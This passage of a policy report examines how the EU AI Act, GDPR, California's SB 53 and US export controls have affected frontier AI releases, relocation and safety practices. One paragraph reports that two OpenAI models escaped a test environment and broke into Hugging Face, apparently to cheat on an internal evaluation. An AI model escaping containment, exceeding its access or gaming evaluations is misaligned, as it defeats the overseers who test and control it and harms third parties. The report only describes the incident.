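Delays became less common. In the first five months of 2026, all four companies brought every publicly released model to the EU and UK without delay. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had become more commercial, with larger compliance departments and more to gain from selling widely, and because regulators had clarified what data protection law required. The trend continued after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but this is only weak evidence that the duties are harmless, because nobody could yet enforce them.

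Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, two months after the data end. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (see also Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). According to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026), the GovAI researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers. One of them, John Lidiard, said that policymakers should consider delays when they design and apply AI rules (quoted in Markeviciute, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

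The figures treat a week's delay the same as a permanent absence, and a minor model the same as a major one. Because they compare releases with those in the United States, they would not show an effect if a company changed a model everywhere to satisfy EU law, or delayed it everywhere. The dataset covers only four large American companies, which can afford more lawyers than a start-up. It records where companies released their models, not where they trained them.

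Reviewing models before release does not necessarily keep them off the market. In China, a public AI service must pass a security assessment and register with the government before it launches. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. That total excludes models that failed or that developers never submitted. The Chinese rules also control political content, so they are not closely comparable to a review for catastrophic risk.

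### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT and restored the service four weeks later, after responding to the regulator's concerns.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released before Italy's ban ended, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. It compared Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Austrian and French users. The fall of about half was in how often programmers with an employer or other organisation on their profile published a finished version of their software, which is a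 rare event. On an average day 2.4% of them did so, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of the same programmers' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for programmers without an organisation.

The researchers replaced that paper a year later with a larger study that reached a different conclusion. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the control group and compared the four working days before the Easter break with the same days a week earlier. The ban had no significant effect overall on the amount or quality of code. The 95% confidence interval for their main measure, the chance that a programmer produced anything on a given day, runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. Programmers closed fewer "issues", however,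 which are the reported bugs and requests attached to a project.

Less experienced programmers seem to have done slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 8% more likely to produce something, although that result is weak after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes, and this result holds after the correction. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had trouble spotting ChatGPT's mistakes, but they acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

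*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, did find an overall loss. It estimates that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%, based on a short period around the ban. The two studies measure output differently, so neither refutes the other, but a loss of half now looks very unlikely.

Many Italians tried to get around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) hides a person's location from websites by routing their connection through another country. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than a prediction based on other EU countries. Over the week, use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9%. These figures cover all internet users and do not measure how many reached ChatGPT. Many employers forbid such tools, so getting around the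 block was probably easier at home than at work.

Because people evaded the ban, both studies probably understate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely. Programmers could also use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's launch. AI models now do far more of programmers' work and make fewer mistakes, so withdrawing one today would probably harm users more.

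### OpenEvidence leaves Europe

The clearest case of a company blaming the AI Act for a withdrawal is OpenEvidence, an American service that answers doctors' questions using published research. It became unavailable throughout the EU and UK on 27 April 2026, according to *The Need for Regulatory Certainty on Medical AI* (De Angelis, Sacchi and colleagues, 2026). The company reported about 18 million consultations a month.

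OpenEvidence blamed its withdrawal from the UK and EU on "mounting regulatory uncertainty" about AI systems there, "including, among other rules, the EU Artificial Intelligence Act", in a website notice reproduced by the Spanish-language article *OpenEvidence*. The notice also had a political purpose. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* reports that the company used it to invite users to "make their voice heard". Because the company lost users by withdrawing, its complaint is more believable than if it had only threatened to leave.

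It is less clear which rule was responsible. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, yet British doctors lost the service too. According to Telecare Aware, British guidance had been following the EU's approach. Britain and the EU both regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, and a service that advises doctors could come close to meeting that definition. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk medical software, but they did not yet apply in April 2026.

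The duties also differ from those of frontier developers, such as testing powerful models for catastrophic risks. OpenEvidence's problem was how Europe would classify a medical product. Uncertainty about classification could deter a company even if the final requirements turned out to be light.

The company continued to expand elsewhere. In September, it announced plans to reach doctors in poorer countries across Africa and Asia (Landi, 2026, *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*). These plans change where the company offers its service but not where it develops it.

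### American export controls on models

On 12 June 2026, a US export control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order disrupted access to frontier models more than any European rule had. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that officials feared users could bypass the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Earlier US export controls on AI had covered chips, not models.

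Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans, much as firms apply EU rules worldwide under the Brussels effect. Officials later reversed the decision on Fable 5 but also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

GovAI concludes that American national-security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is. The order also had a safety purpose, since it concerned a possible failure of safeguards. But unlike a safety rule such as California's SB 53, which sets out in advance what developers must publish and report, the order took effect at once, named particular models and restricted people by nationality.

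Foreign competitors quickly advertised their independence from Washington. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and promoted it as available across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this and two similar announcements as responses to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but training a frontier model takes much longer than a day. They also report that Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before June, and low prices are an obvious explanation.

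A lasting ban on foreign nationals would give a developer a much stronger reason to move than a reporting duty does. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and that such a ban bars most of the laboratories' engineers from using their best models. They overstate the problem, because many people born abroad have become American citizens. Still, losing even a quarter of its researchers would harm a developer far more than having to write a safety framework.

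Austria has made a proposal to attract Anthropic, but this isn't evidence that the company wants to move. Anthropic could open an Austrian office without American permission, but copying a model under US export controls to Vienna would count as an export. The office might therefore be unable to use the models that make the company attractive to Austria.

### Chinese training in foreign data centres

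Computing has moved across borders in response to controls on chips. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but the controls generally did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore.

The *Wall Street Journal* described one such operation in June 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each carrying 15 hard drives full of training data. Sending that much data over the internet would have taken months and might have attracted attention. The engineers' company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, where they planned to train a model and take the results home. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest models in South-East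 Asia.

The companies moved only their computing abroad and kept their researchers, head offices and most of their customers in China. Unlike China's Bitcoin miners, they did not have to ship machines abroad, because foreign data centres already had the chips. Training therefore looks easier to separate from the rest of a developer's work than the cost of building a data centre suggests. But these companies had an unusually strong motive to move, because they could not legally buy the best chips in China.

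American policy may not be the only reason Chinese developers use Nvidia chips abroad. After the US government allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the Chinese government discouraged developers from buying it, in order to increase demand for Chinese chips, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

National-security rules have also led a smaller AI company to move its head office. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents on top of other companies' models, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. American officials had been examining a US investment in the company under rules that restrict funding for Chinese AI. Manus moved both its legal seat and key staff. It could do this within months because it was young and had no data centres of its own.

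The United States has since tried to close the route through foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule depends on who uses the chips as well as where they are. When banks booked swaps in London, American regulators similarly proposed to cover foreign affiliates according to who owned them.

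It is too early to measure how much computing the new rule will stop. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*The Business Times*, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign data centres.

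## Whether AI rules changed developers' safety practices

The main purpose of most frontier AI rules is to change how developers test and protect their models, which can happen even when a developer neither relocates nor withholds a product. It is hard to tell whether the rules have had this effect, because the leading developers were already doing much of what they require.

### Practice before the rules

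Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024, when no law required them to. They were already testing new models for dangerous capabilities and reporting the results in documents called system cards or model cards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised governments, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, that they would write and publish such frameworks. CSIS counts 20 signatories.

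Twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54% overall. The scores measure what companies promised rather than what they did, and many promises were too vague to check. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development.

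In a passage of SB 53 reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, California's legislators noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a developer meets SB 53's reporting duty on new models if its system cards already contain the required information. Attributing every document published under SB 53 to the law would therefore overstate its effect, because developers were already doing some of this work.

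The date for the "before" measurement is also hard to choose. The EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025 and Newsom signed SB 53 that September, so developers could have begun to adjust before either had legal force. In December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) rated companies' safety practices as still below the standard of the EU Code. That is a reasonable baseline for SB 53 and for EU enforcement, but it is too late to be one for the Code itself.

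### Who signed and what they published

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. No large Chinese developer is on the list.

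Seven outside reviewers graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect.

| Developer | EU Code | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Safety framework by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C+ | C+ | Fuller, but weaker pledge to pause |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | C | Fuller, but weaker pledge to pause |
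| Google DeepMind | Signed | C | C | Fuller, but weaker pledge to pause |
| Meta | Refused | D | D+ | Fuller, but weaker pledge to pause |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | D | F | Fuller, but no link to release decisions |
| Mistral | Signed | – | F | No full framework published |
| Z.ai | Not signed | D | D− | None published |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | D− | D− | None published |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | D | F | None published |

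Signing the voluntary Code was not associated with better grades. Meta refused to sign and was the only company to improve, while Mistral signed the whole Code and came last. But the AI Act and SB 53 apply to Meta regardless, so its improvement could be a response to those laws.

The grades also depend on who awards them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers can add safety controls themselves. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents, so a company that does more than it publishes would get too low a grade.

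Five American developers published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic released its framework 13 days before California's SB 53 took effect (*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its safety work, so much of the new document describes existing practice for regulators.

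OpenAI's new document probably does make one substantive change, which is to cover "harmful manipulation". OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The EU Code calls for developers of the most powerful models to assess harmful manipulation, and SB 53 does not. Google DeepMind has also added manipulation to its framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers added it in 2025, along with the risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The Code is the most likely reason for OpenAI's reversal, though more capable models also gave every developer reason to track more risks.

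Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. SB 53 may have encouraged this, because a developer now risks a fine of up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, and a vaguer framework is harder to break. Competition is a better-documented explanation. Some of the companies made their pledges conditional on what competitors do, and Stelling and colleagues had found weakened commitments before SB 53 took effect.

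### Training-data summaries before and after enforcement

The clearest evidence that an AI rule changed developers' behaviour concerns copyright and privacy more than safety. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train each new general-purpose model. The Commission could not penalise developers who ignored this requirement until 2 August 2026.

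Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reviewed the five summaries they could find and reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). Two of them belong to the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin that has kept counting summaries since. The later figures come from the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

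| Date | Summaries found | Models that appear to lack a required summary |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

Part of the increase reflects new models. Kieran Maynard, who analysed the early summaries on a personal website, points out that developers have until August 2027 to describe models launched before August 2025, so those with no newer model do not have to publish yet. But new launches cannot explain the change for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which both came out in late 2025, had no summary in March 2026 and have one now. Customers and competitors had no obvious new reason to ask for these documents that summer, so the prospect of fines is the likely cause.

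Enforcement also affected companies that had made no voluntary commitment. Meta has published summaries despite refusing to sign the Code. In August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

Most of the summaries are of little use to readers. In August the lab's average grade was about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites it collected text from, although the official template asks for them. Several used wording such as "may use", which leaves it unclear whether the company took a step. The lab wants more disclosure and grades according to its own reading of the law, but anyone can check whether a summary lists websites. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports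 a similar response to a California law on training data, with OpenAI and Anthropic describing their data only in broad terms in their first filings.

### Testing and release decisions

There is much less evidence that the rules changed how developers test their models. A developer can comply with SB 53 without running any new tests. It must report whether outsiders evaluated a model but does not have to hire any. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) adds that the law does not specify how to test a model's safeguards or require repeated checks after release.

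Outside testing expanded in 2026 through voluntary agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. CSIS links the government's new interest in this testing to Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, although neither SB 53 nor the AI Act required it to.

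The first public dispute under SB 53 was over OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of that ability. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

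Because of SB 53, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, not just a promise, and OpenAI had to defend its reading of the framework in public. But OpenAI had already launched the model, and there is no sign that the dispute changed the model.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. In August, OpenAI found that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and paused some internal work on it until security improved. The company said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

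This is the best example of a developer slowing its own work for safety, but the break-in is a more likely cause than the law. OpenAI later asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, which suggests it did not think SB 53 already required this. Losing a month's sales could also cost a large developer hundreds of times the maximum fine for one violation, so public embarrassment or the fear of another break-in would be a stronger reason to pause than the fine.

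The break-in also revealed gaps in what regulators learn. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation, according to which it was unclear how the law applied to the incident, because the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. The Chinese-language article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

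SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident to California, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state keeps these reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that these summaries are confidential too. The law might therefore be improving practice inside companies in ways that outsiders can't see.

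### What earlier rules would predict

Under the GDPR, websites dropped outside vendors at the deadline and took most of them back when few penalties followed. By contrast, the largest AI developers ignored the duty to publish training-data summaries until the Commission could fine them. The Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Even so, 34% of models lacked a required summary in early August (20 of 59, counting one model per summary) and 37% lacked one in December (46 of 126). These shares are approximate because some summaries cover several models, but they show no sign that compliance is rising.

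Enforcement could easily weaken. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when its new powers took effect. A developer that expects those staff to be busy with other work has little reason to replace a vague summary with a good one.

The drug law of 1962, Sarbanes-Oxley and the GDPR all burdened small firms most, but small developers wrote the best training-data summaries. One summary by Pleias, a French start-up, got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, while each of OpenAI's got a C+ and a D+. Small open-source developers often publish their data anyway and have fewer trade secrets or copyright lawsuits to worry about, so their good grades are little evidence of how much safety work would burden them. Monitoring a model throughout its training takes engineers and computing power.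 Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Fortune that requiring such monitoring could give established developers a "moat" against newer ones. SB 53's revenue threshold avoids much of this problem. No study has yet measured whether AI safety rules reduced the number of new developers.

The dispute over drugs approved just before a deadline raises the possibility that AI developers will also do worse work in a hurry. If haste explained the poor summaries of August 2026, later ones should be better. But OpenAI's grades are identical for every model assessed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the company decided how much to reveal and kept to it. Neither California nor the EU has to approve a frontier model before release, so no government review could be rushed to meet a deadline. Commercial pressure to launch quickly may make developers' own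 tests worse, but safety rules did not create that pressure.

### Better laggards or more paperwork?

The best argument for these rules is that they could improve safety practices at developers that would otherwise do little. Stelling and colleagues' scores imply that the median company could triple its score by adopting what at least one competitor already promises. Voluntary commitments had not achieved this. Mistral and Z.ai signed at Seoul, but two years later neither had published a full framework. How Meta and the Chinese developers responded to the rule on training data suggests that a binding duty can influence such companies when a regulator can fine them. The Future of Life Institute also found in 2025 that Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese developers a stronger baseline than Western developers on some measures.

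The argument that the rules mostly produce paperwork is based on companies' safety frameworks. The longer frameworks of 2026 often lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a named person with the power to stop a release. At xAI, crossing a danger threshold triggered no procedure that affected the release decision, so a longer framework had no effect on releases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that frontier developers are disclosing less overall, and that independent tests do not always confirm their results.

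Both arguments can be right about different companies. A duty to publish a framework would require almost nothing new of Anthropic, while Mistral would have to write down for the first time who decides whether a model is safe. So far the rules have visibly changed what developers disclose and may have changed which risks they assess, but they have not been shown to have led any developer to delay or alter a model.

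### A study that could settle the question

The existing grades are too few and too crude for difference-in-differences. Chinese developers look like a natural control group for SB 53, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's models fall below the law's computing threshold. On the institute's grading scale, where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1, the average for the five American developers fell from 1.72 to 1.52 between December 2025 and July 2026. The average for the three Chinese developers fell from 0.90 to 0.47. The estimated effect of the law is

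(1.52 − 1.72) − (0.47 − 0.90) = +0.23,

or a little less than the difference between a C and a C+. If the reviewers had given DeepSeek a D− instead of an F, the estimate would have been zero.

Comparing large developers' safety practices before and after EU enforcement began in August 2026 would not isolate the effect of the rules either. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so any later improvement could be a response to the break-in.

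The EU's AI Office could solve this problem by choosing at random which developers to inspect first. It has too few staff to inspect them all at once anyway.

- Treated group: half of the developers with models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, drawn by lot and told to expect a full inspection in 2027.
- Comparison group: the other half, told that their inspection will come in 2028.
- Outcome: the share of a fixed set of secret attacks that get past each new model's safeguards on its launch day, as measured by an outside institute. The AI Office would also record how long outside testers had before launch and whether their findings delayed or changed the model.
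- Date: the draw would take place in January 2027, and the study would cover models launched from February 2027 to January 2028. Models from 2026 would provide the baseline.

An accident or a new competitor would affect both groups of developers, so it would not favour either one on average. If a serious incident forced the AI Office to inspect a developer early, the researchers would still count that developer in its original group. Otherwise the developers with the worst incidents would all end up in the inspected group.

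The main weakness is the small number of developers. Suppose there are twelve, and the share of successful attacks typically varies between them by 10 percentage points (one standard deviation) after adjusting for the baseline. The smallest effect that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

3.1 × 10 × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 18 percentage points.

The study could therefore miss a modest improvement. It would also understate the law's effect if developers in the comparison group improved their safeguards early, to prepare for 2028 or because they copied the companies under inspection.
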